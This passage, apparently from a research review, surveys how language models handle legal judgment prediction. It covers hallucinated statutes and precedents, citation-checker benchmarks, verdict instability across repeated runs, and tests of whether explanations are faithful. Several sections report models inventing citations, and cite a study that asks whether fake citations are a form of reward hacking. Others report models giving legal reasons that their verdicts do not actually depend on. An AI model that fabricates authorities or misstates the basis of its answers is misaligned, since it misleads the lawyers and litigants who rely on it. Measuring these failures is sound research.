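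The models hallucinated 66.9% of their 441 mentions of precedents and 14.8% of their 2,575 mentions of statutes. This is probably because legal writing repeatedly cites the same few codes, so their articles appear often in training data, while most precedents appear rarely. OpenAI's o3 produced 539 of the 676 hallucinated mentions, so these totals mostly reflect that one model.

When the text of the relevant statutes was added to one of the prompts, the combined hallucination rate fell from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's improvement is doubtful. Its hallucinated mentions rose from 16 to 17, and its rate fell only because it cited more law overall. One of the researchers had picked the relevant articles by hand, which is more help than an automatic search would reliably give.

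*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested judgment prediction directly and gives figures for small models. Each model received the facts of 535 Taiwanese criminal cases, five from each of 107 categories of offence, and produced the applicable provisions, its reasoning and a judgment. The table breaks down the provisions cited by six of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Correct | Non-existent | Real but inapplicable |
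|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.6% | 15.8% | 83.6% |
| Breeze-7B | 7 billion | 2.6% | 13.8% | 83.6% |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 8 billion | 9.9% | 15.1% | 75.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 0.4% | 28.3% | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 0.3% | 9.9% | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | 5.7% | 24.1% | 70.2% |

A low fabrication rate alone does not show that a model cites the right law, since a model that cited article 1 of the Criminal Code in every case would never invent a provision and would be useless. The model that invented the fewest provisions, gpt-oss-120b, also cited almost no correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented far more but was right far more often.

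All three small models invented about 14% to 16% of the provisions they cited, so small size did not make fabrication unusually common here. Llama-Taiwan-8B had the most correct citations of any model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to memorised court judgments in its training data. Strict matching may partly explain the low scores overall. The comparison covered paragraphs and items within an article, so citing the right article but the wrong paragraph probably counted as an error.

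These models saw only the facts. Invented statutes may well be rarer on PredEx, where a model can copy citations from the court's reasoning, but the PredEx scores do not measure this.

The fabrication rate per answer also depends on how often a model cites anything. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), 5.3% of answers from an untuned OLMo-2 model contained a citation, compared with 76% from the instruction-tuned version, so the untuned model had far fewer chances to invent one.

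Recalling precedents without looking them up is hard for models of every size. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described legal questions from 1,000 US judgments to 21 models and asked which authorities the court had cited. The best model scored 6.8 out of 100, and Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion parameters, scored 2.5. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers named a specific authority instead of abstaining. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 97%.

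A real and relevant precedent counts as wrong if the court did not cite it, so the 97% is not a fabrication rate. In a further test, the team told the models to say when they were uncertain. The models declined more often, but the citations they did give were no more accurate.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates for agents, which are models that can search for law and work in several steps. Three specialised legal agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters made at least one error in 92.4%, 91.4% and 91.1% of their runs, respectively. On judgment prediction, 81% of runs across the tested systems contained an error of legal substance.

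These rates are not comparable with the Taiwanese ones because *LexAgentHallu* counts 27 types of error, including wrong deadlines and omitted facts, and its closed questions are unusually hard. Zhou and colleagues kept only the closed questions that six other models had failed on every attempt. About two-thirds of the small agents' correct answers to these questions still came with an error of legal substance, which is a more useful result for judging explanations.

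Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The hallucination rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number, so the true error rates are higher.

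### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Suppose a model explains its verdict in the Central Bank of India's appeal with this sentence: "The company defaulted on a loan of ten million rupees, so section 176 of the Indian Contract Act let the bank sell the sugar and puts its claim above wages." An entailment check on the whole sentence would give one label without showing which part was wrong. The checker should first split the sentence into claims that can be true or false separately, keeping each authority with the proposition it is meant to support.

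| Claim | Text to consult | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company defaulted on its loan | The judgment | Supported |
| The loan was for ten million rupees | The judgment | Left open, so possibly invented |
| Section 176 exists | The Act | It does |
| Section 176 lets a creditor sell pledged goods after a default | The section | Supported, if the creditor gives notice |
| Section 176 puts the creditor's claim above wages | The section | The section says nothing about wages |
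| Section 176 governs this sale | The section and the judgment | Doubtful, because a public authority had taken the sugar from the bank |

The first two rows are ordinary entailment checks with the case text as premise. The third is a lookup, in which a program extracts the reference, standardizes it and searches a legal database. The last three need the text of the authority. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which evaluates Chinese legal research reports, checks citations in the same order: whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the claim.

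Checkers easily mistake a shared topic for support. Section 176 and the appeal are both about pledged goods, so the claim about wages looks plausible. To prevent this mistake, the verification prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) requires the checking model to confirm that any quoted words appear in the source, to read the cited page instead of judging the case in general, and to reject a citation that merely discusses the same area of law.

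Another check is whether the provision was in force at the relevant time. A repealed statute is real but may no longer apply, and it can look invented because a database of current law may omit it.

### What detectors catch and miss

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested the entailment step on its own. They built 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A quarter of the claims followed from the decision, half contradicted it, and a quarter added something it did not contain. Seven models read the full decision and labelled each claim, with accuracy ranging from 81% to 97%. The smallest model with a stated size had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to an 8-billion-parameter checker.

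The models detected contradictions much more reliably than they detected missing support. On average they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims with no basis in the decision. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 4.4% and 48.8%. This is a serious weakness for checking explanations, because an invented detail often doesn't contradict anything in the decision.

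The models had the most trouble with claims that added a precedent the decision never mentioned. They labelled 72% of these correctly on average, but Llama-3.3-70B labelled only 24% correctly. Among the contradicted claims, the hardest attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge, or a dissenting judge's view to the majority. A checker that confuses the two could also confuse a court's finding with a lawyer's argument.

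One difficult claim described a conviction as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the section number of the traffic law, so the benchmark labels the claim as not found. But the description is legally accurate, and models that accepted it probably used knowledge from their training.

The high scores may also overstate some of the models' ability. Demir and Canbaz apparently used Gemini 3 Flash to generate the claims, and that model had the highest accuracy when it labelled them.

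Liu and colleagues tested the whole process on excerpts from US legal briefs, half of which contained planted citation errors, and on case summaries that language models had written. Most of their detectors could search legal databases and the web in up to 30 steps.

| Detector | Share of its flags that were right | Share of errors it found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without search | 14.6% | 35.1% |
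| Qwen3-8B, with search | 12.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with search | 28.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, with search | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

The 8-billion-parameter model is not usable as a checker. With search, seven of its eight flags were false alarms, and it missed most of the errors. The larger models did better, but even GPT-5's flags were mostly false alarms.

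All the detectors that used search, except Qwen3-8B, found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. Fabrications that models produce themselves are probably harder to find, because Liu and colleagues created non-existent cases by citing law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, while a model is likely to invent a case in a real series. Wrong page references were the hardest errors to find, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of them. It found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented content, but weaker models found only about half of these two types.

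Checking a citation from memory is no substitute for looking it up. In *LegalCiteBench*, models without search had to find and correct planted errors in volume numbers, page numbers and the names of law reports. Qwen3-14B scored 52 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45.

Models scored higher when asked to judge whether a cited case was the right authority for a situation and to correct it if not. Qwen3-14B and a model with only 1.5 billion parameters both scored 90. The smaller model also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 at naming a case from an anonymous description, although it had recovered almost none of the authorities in the first task. So small a model is unlikely to know the case law this well. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so someone should check these results by hand before relying on them.

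*LexAgentHallu* has no comparable scores because it measures how often agents make errors, not how well detectors find them.

### When the database is incomplete

A lookup can only show that an authority is missing from a particular database. If the database is incomplete, real citations look invented.

Ovcharov asked four commercial models 100 questions each about Ukrainian law and used a program to look up every statute they cited in a database of statutes that Ukrainian courts had cited. When the database contained about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the models' citations appeared to be invented. Ten weeks later it contained 331 million records, and the apparent fabrication rate for the same answers was 0.1% to 1.1%.

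Ovcharov also compared some of the flagged citations with a separate register of legislation. The small database had flagged 54 citations by a fifth system, which searched for law before answering, and all 54 were real. The large database flagged only four citations. Two were the invented articles of the Civil Code and the Housing Code, and one was a real article of the Labour Code that no decision in the database had cited. The fourth was article 261 of the Labour Code, which may have been repealed, though Ovcharov could not establish whether it had ever existed.

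Rarely cited law disappears first from a small database. If a database holds a random fraction *p* of all citation records, and courts have cited an article *k* times, the chance that the article appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The early database held about one record for every 700 in the later one. At that rate, an article with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear, but one with 100 citations has only a 13% chance. With this calculation, Ovcharov reproduced the scores from the small database to within about 0.02 on average, without any information about the models' accuracy. A model that cites obscure but correct provisions therefore looks worse than one that cites only famous ones.

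As with rare contradictions, false flags can outnumber correct ones when fabrication is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's citations are invented and the database contains 85% of the real ones. The lookup will flag all the invented citations and 15% of the real ones, which is about 15.9% of all citations. Roughly 94% of those flags will be false.

The large database was more complete, which fixed the false alarms, but all four models had nearly perfect scores against it, and 100 questions were too few to separate any two of them. The scores also measure only whether the cited articles exist, and a model can cite only real articles but still misstate them or apply them to the wrong facts.

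Precedents are harder to check than statutes. A checker can compare a section number with the official text of an Act, which has a known last section, but it may have no complete list of judgments. CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, lacked 132 of the genuine citations in the test by Liu and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinations. GPT-5 flagged 25%, because it more often looked for other evidence. Free databases also often lack official page numbers, which helps explain why detectors did so badly on page references.

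A third label avoids some of these false accusations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* labels a legal citation "unverifiable" rather than fabricated when CourtListener has no match. Of all the academic and legal citations in the study, 42.9% were fabricated and 35.4% were unverifiable. Counting the unverifiable citations as fabricated would have raised the apparent fabrication rate to 78.3%.

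## Verdicts that change when the same case is asked again

Contradictions and invented law leave traces in a single answer, but instability shows only when someone submits the same case again.

### Five hundred appeals that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models change their verdicts when asked the same case again, using 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which two judges outvoted a third. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told it to make both sides equally strong, hide the result and change the names, since language models have almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The resulting questions average 665 words.

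Three commercial models received every question 20 times, in identical words and at temperature 0. They had to reason step by step about which party should win, and a follow-up request then asked for a single name. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define

stability = (runs that gave the most common answer) / (all runs)

With two possible answers, stability ranges from 50% to 100%. A question counts as unstable for a model if the 20 runs did not all give the same answer.

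| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Share | Verdicts that matched the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The share of questions found to be unstable depends on the number of runs. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, 20 runs have a 64% chance of showing it, but 10 runs have only a 40% chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a stability just under 100% on many questions, so more runs would probably have found more unstable ones.

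A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model to the same question and found none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. For example, they disagreed about whether to uphold a restriction on commercial speech because they disagreed about whether it was broader than the state's interest required.

All three models date from 2024, but newer commercial models can also give different answers at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, choose between two chatbots' answers to each of 50 prompts in ten runs. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 80% of the prompts. The same chatbot won overall in every run, so the overall result did not show that individual verdicts were changing.

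### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Temperature 0 should make a model's answers repeatable, but the scores behind each token can still vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

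A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the batch. The order affects rounding, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores depending on which other requests arrive with it, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. If "accepted" and "rejected" have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse the verdict. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a fixed batch, and that the variation often comes from the changing batches rather than from rounding alone.

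Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not test why the verdicts changed in their experiment, because the models were proprietary. They suggest that the changes may come from the order in which numbers are added, hardware differences between servers, and how work is divided among processors whose loads change.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which removes the effect of other users, and still found differences from prompt caching, in which a server reuses stored calculations for the start of a prompt it has already processed. Legal software that puts the same instruction before every judgment could easily trigger caching. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, made the differences larger.

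Such small disturbances matter mainly when the model gives two answers nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of processor and found that those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 varied almost not at all.

Whether a model gives its verdict before or after its reasons probably matters too. In the PredEx format the verdict comes first, so a repeat run can reverse it only if the two outcomes were nearly tied at that point. The models in the split-appeals experiment reasoned first, so their answers could diverge at any token. If each of 500 tokens had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, 39% of repeat runs would diverge somewhere, though many would differ only in wording.

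### Small open models

Small models can give the same verdict every time a prompt is repeated. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) each compared 100 pairs of answers. Repeating the prompt changed none of their verdicts, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 43 of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts and 30 of Qwen3-8B's.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern with legal contracts. Qwen-3.5-9B labelled 30 items under four versions of the request, three times each. Identical requests always produced the same label, but switching versions changed as many as 24 of 90 paired labels. A repeatable verdict can therefore still depend on legally irrelevant differences in the request. At temperature 0, a model can repeat "accepted" just as reliably when that verdict is only slightly more probable than the alternative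 as when it is far more probable.

At higher temperatures the program draws tokens at random, and small models vary much more. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times, and called a model "sure" of an answer if it gave that answer at least nine times. Here are the results for two of the models on a general-knowledge test with four options per question.

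| Model | Temperature | Questions with a sure answer | Sure answers that were right | Sure but wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.7 | 62% | 80% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 16% |

At higher temperatures, the small model gave the same answer across runs less often, but when it did, that answer was more likely to be correct. Its average accuracy fell only slightly, from 64.5% to 61.6%, and varied by a few tenths of a point between runs at each temperature. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers far less often, but it also repeated nearly all its mistakes. At temperature 0.3, its answers were consistent but wrong on 18% of the questions, and inconsistent and wrong on only 1%.

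These are general-knowledge questions with one-letter answers, so the percentages do not carry over to appeals. Lowering the temperature still makes verdicts on appeals more stable, because it always makes the likelier verdict more frequent. A stability figure should therefore come with the temperature and the number of runs.

### Using disagreement to find hallucinations

Several hallucination detectors sample a model repeatedly, on the assumption that correct statements recur from run to run while invented ones vary. In an explanation of the Central Bank of India's appeal, for instance, the statement "the loan was for ten million rupees" would be suspect if other runs gave five million, two million or no figure.

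*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced an early version of a method that detects hallucinations by comparing a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, and tested it on biographies written by GPT-3. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to run it. The model writes a main answer at temperature 0 and several more at temperature 1. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with the extra answers, for example by counting shared words or running an entailment check. Sentences that the extra answers do not support get a high score, and those scoring above a chosen threshold count as hallucinations.

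Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. In its simplest form, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, the measure is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k* and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model accepts the bank's appeal in 14 of 20 runs and rejects it in six. Its stability is 14/20 = 70%, and its entropy is

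H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats

(A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms.) Other splits give these values:

| Accepted–rejected | Stability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 100% | 0 |
| 19–1 | 95% | 0.20 |
| 14–6 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 10–10 | 50% | 0.69 |

For a verdict with two outcomes, entropy ranks cases the same way stability does, so it adds nothing. It is more useful for explanations, where 20 runs may word two or three arguments in 20 different ways. "The bank ranks first because it holds the pledge" and "As holder of the pledge, the bank has priority" belong in one cluster because they make the same argument in different words.

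*HalluScan* divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when every answer differs. When there are only two possible verdicts, even a 10–10 split over 20 runs would score just 0.23, which could make the verdicts seem consistent. Dividing by ln 2 instead would give the even split a score of 1.

A long explanation makes many claims, and two runs may discuss different ones without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues first split such texts into claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and the program averages the entropy over the questions. Clustering can still go wrong, as in one of their examples, where the program treated a full date and the year alone as different meanings. A legal checker could make the same mistake when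 one answer cites a section and another cites its subsection.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy on short answers. The average covers trivia, science and arithmetic tasks and several models, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the newer benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.595 and checks in the style of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, while the best run of BEACON's own detector, which combines 31 signals, reached 0.825. Researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune the old ones, but the result suggests that semantic entropy may not reach 0.79 on a new task. Neither evaluation used court judgments.

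Another drawback is that the program must generate many answers and compare them in pairs, which takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a method that matches the usual performance with 41% fewer generated answers on average.

### Looking for contradictions between runs

If two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, developed a way to provoke such pairs. Each pair consists of a sentence from the original text and a new one generated for the same place, so the contradiction is between two outputs rather than within one.

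The program reduces each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "section 176", "entitles the bank to" and "sell the sugar". It deletes the object and prompts the model to write a new sentence that fills the gap, given the text up to that point. Without the gap, the model might paraphrase its original sentence or move on to another topic. If the model now writes that section 176 entitles the bank only to keep the sugar, the two sentences conflict. A second model explains whether the sentences contradict each other, then answers yes or no.

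In encyclopedia-style descriptions, Mündler and colleagues provoked contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When models checked text from ChatGPT for contradictions, ChatGPT itself found 83% of them, and 84% of those it flagged were real. Vicuna-13B found only 25%, though 90% of those it flagged were real. These are 2023 models, and newer small ones may do better, but a team should measure how many contradictions its checker misses before trusting it when it finds none. Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original text.

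Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, used contradictions to test what four language models could recall about US federal cases. For questions with no ready answer in a database, such as a case's central holding, each model answered twice at temperature 1, and GPT-4 judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. By this measure, the models hallucinated in at least 59% of answers about a case's core legal question and at least 63% of answers about its central holding.

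To check GPT-4's decisions, two researchers from Dahl and colleagues' team independently labelled the answers to 100 queries. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.87 with one researcher and 0.77 with the other, while the two researchers scored 0.79 with each other. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as a human labeller for this task, but this is weak evidence of how well a small model would do the same checking.

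The models had only the name and citation of each case, so these rates are probably much higher than they would be if the prompt had included the judgment. They are also only lower bounds on the rate of hallucination, because a model that gives the same false answer twice passes the test.

### Unanimous and wrong

When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 what had happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, it tended to answer that the litigation had ended there. That is often false, because the Court sends many cases back to lower courts. But the answers agreed with each other, so the method counted no hallucination.

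In the extreme case, a model that rejects every appeal would be wrong on 1,522 of the 3,044 appeals in the PredEx test set, because half of them succeeded. Its stability would be 100% and its entropy zero on every case, right or wrong, so an error detector based on either measure would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The untuned Llama-2-7B in the PredEx experiment may have come close to this.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's wrong answer at temperature 0, generated 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied.

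| Model and question set | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivia | 0.45 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy worked well on errors that varied when the model was asked the same question again, but failed completely on errors the model repeated. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but their repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. This kind of detector may therefore become less useful as models improve, because it cannot find a larger share of the remaining errors.

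In the legal experiments, too, some answers that never changed were wrong. In the contract experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B gave the same label in all 12 requests for 20 of the 30 items, and four of those 20 labels were wrong. In the split appeals, Claude 3.5 never changed its answer on 447 of the 500 questions. Its overall match rate with the court was 52.9%, so even if all the matches were among those 447 questions, at most about 59% of its stable verdicts matched the court.

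Dahl and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and compared how often they matched the model's main answer with how often the main answer was right. For a well-calibrated model, the two rates would be similar. The average gap was 42 percentage points for Llama-2-13B, compared with 19 for GPT-4 and 6 for Google's PaLM 2. All the models repeated their main answers more often than those answers were right.

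Asking a second model can help catch errors that the first keeps repeating. Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks with long answers. When a model kept giving the same answer, the other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong.

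This remedy is probably weaker for verdicts. Two models that get a trivia question wrong will often give different answers, but an appeal has only one wrong outcome, so two mistaken models must agree. In the split-appeals experiment, the models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time and with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training may have produced similar answers.

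### Legal doubt or a fault in the system

When three experienced judges split two to one, a model that favours different sides on different runs may seem to reflect real doubt about the law. The expert's finding that both analyses were sound supports this view. Human judges vary too, but litigants cannot have a judge decide the same case repeatedly to check. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, treats being able to measure a model's uncertainty as an advantage, because lawyers and judges can use the measurement to decide when to be sceptical.

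The instability seems to have come mainly from the individual models rather than from doubt about the law, which should have made all three waver on mostly the same questions. Their unstable questions overlapped only slightly. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability were independent, and the correlations between their stability scores were just 0.12 to 0.18. However, every question in the set was hard, which would weaken any correlation with difficulty.

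At temperature 0, a 14–6 split between verdicts reflects small numerical disturbances near a tie, and its proportions need not match the model's own probabilities. At temperature 1, the split estimates those probabilities, but they may be badly calibrated. The way an answer is extracted can also change the result. In a legal scenario discussed in *Generative Gap Filling*, one extraction method implied that the verdict would flip at least 28% of the time, while another implied at most 3.5%.

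The parties to an appeal need one decision with a reason behind it. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss, and the difficulty of the case did not excuse him. When a model gives two different verdicts on the same case and the system shows the user only one, the advice depends on chance, even if the explanations for both are reasonable. This is a fault in how the system presents its answer, whether or not the law is settled.

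Legal doubt is a weak justification for changed verdicts in the Indian datasets, because the prompt usually contains much of the court's reasoning. The exceptions are appeals with mixed results and judgments that lost their decisive passage when the text was cut.

Users should therefore see the split as well as the majority verdict. For the bank's appeal, the display could read "accepted in 14 of 20 runs", followed by the main argument from each side and the point on which they diverge. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model would accept the appeal. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 48% to 85%, which includes an even split. The runs also all use the same wording, and in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), rewording a question about legal interpretation produced both possible answers in nearly every case.

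A unanimous result should come with a figure for how often the model's unanimous verdicts matched the court in earlier test cases of the same kind. For Claude 3.5 on the split appeals, that figure would be at most about 59%.

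## Explanations that the verdict does not depend on

A model's explanation can be true and legally sound but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't give the actual basis for the verdict. For example, a model could accept the Central Bank of India's appeal in all 20 runs only because the judgment contains the phrase "in error", yet explain each time, correctly, that the pledge gave the bank first claim on the sale money.

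An explanation that the verdict does not depend on can mislead someone who uses it to anticipate other verdicts. A lawyer who reads that the pledge was decisive will expect an unsecured lender's appeal to fail, but the model may accept that appeal too because the same phrase appears in the judgment.

### Changing the stated reason

To test an explanation, a researcher changes whatever it presents as decisive, leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. In the bank's case, the edited judgment would describe a loan without security. If the model still accepts the appeal, the verdict probably did not depend on the pledge. The researcher can also delete "in error" and keep the pledge, in which case the verdict should stay the same if it depends on the pledge.

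Two things complicate the test. The pledge and the phrase might each be enough to produce "accepted", in which case removing only one would not change the verdict. A full judgment is also hard to edit cleanly, because the pledge appears on every page and the court's reasoning makes no sense without it. Short statements of fact are easier to edit, as in *JPO* (2026), where legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as a drug quantity, in each of 500 criminal cases.

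Researchers can also have the model choose the edit. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) gives the example of a model that rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked to edit the CV slightly so that the answer becomes "yes", the model replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submit the edited CV in a new session, so that the earlier request cannot influence the answer. If the answer is now "yes", the explanation passes. In two related tests, the model lists or blanks out the words it needs for its answer, and it should then be unable to classify the text without them.

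The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. On film reviews, Llama 2 did best with edits to the text, Mistral-7B with lists of important words and Falcon-40B with blanking out words. A good result on one test therefore did not predict good results on the others, and none of the tests covers free-form reasons like those in a legal explanation.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the editing test with ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. When the prompt had the model identify its reasons before editing, the edits overlapped more with evidence that people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often.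 Agreement with human reasons, which the PredEx comparison with expert extracts measures, is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

Passing the editing test is not strong evidence either. Replacing "excellent" with "terrible" in a film review would change almost any model's answer, so a model can pass by using ordinary knowledge of reviews.

### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied the general test to law. They used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 models, three Llama models, Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ-14B, which was trained for legal reasoning. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and finish with a verdict, so the reasons came first, unlike in PredEx.

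Each model then answered again, given the same facts but a different authority. "Authority" is a loose term here, because it means only a subject category in the US Supreme Court task and an obligation in the contract task.

| Dataset | Question | Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Did the state violate this article? | Article 8 (private life) to Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) | 31.0–58.6% |
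| US Supreme Court | Is this the opinion's main subject? | Criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| CaseHOLD, US decisions | Which of five holdings fits the excerpt? | Name of the cited case to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% |
| ContractNLI, confidentiality agreements | Does the agreement contain this obligation? | Notice of compelled disclosure to no solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, which is unsurprising because the prompt required them to name an authority and the question usually contained the correct one. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor indicator of whether the verdict depends on it.

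Neither size nor legal training made a clear difference. Llama-3.3-70B changed 40.0% of its verdicts on the European cases, in the middle of the range for the smaller models, although it had the highest rate on the Supreme Court cases. Legal-Δ-14B changed 33.3% on the European cases, compared with 26.7% for the general model it was built on here, a difference of two cases in 30. (Its developers did not release the exact base model, so Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the closest public one.)

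A second pair of authorities gave similar results. Replacing Article 6 with Article 14 changed between 46.4% and 65.5% of verdicts in the European cases, and replacing the First Amendment with civil rights changed between 33.3% and 56.7% in the Supreme Court cases.

### What an unchanged verdict means

Two authorities can properly lead to the same verdict, since a state may have violated both articles or neither. A change rate of 40% therefore does not mean that 60% of the explanations were unfaithful.

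In the contract task, the correct answers under the two obligations differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. The tested models changed theirs slightly more often, so their rates on the full sample are not evidence that they ignored the obligation.

Sadhu and colleagues addressed the problem by looking separately at cases in which the correct answers differ. A model that always answers correctly must change its verdict in all of them. The table gives the results for the European cases, along with two control conditions. In one, the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. In the other, they replaced the article with a made-up authority with no legal standing.

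| Model | All cases | Correct answers differ | Reworded question | Made-up authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 48.1% | 13.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 51.9% | 13.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.3% | 23.3% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 21.4% | 14.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

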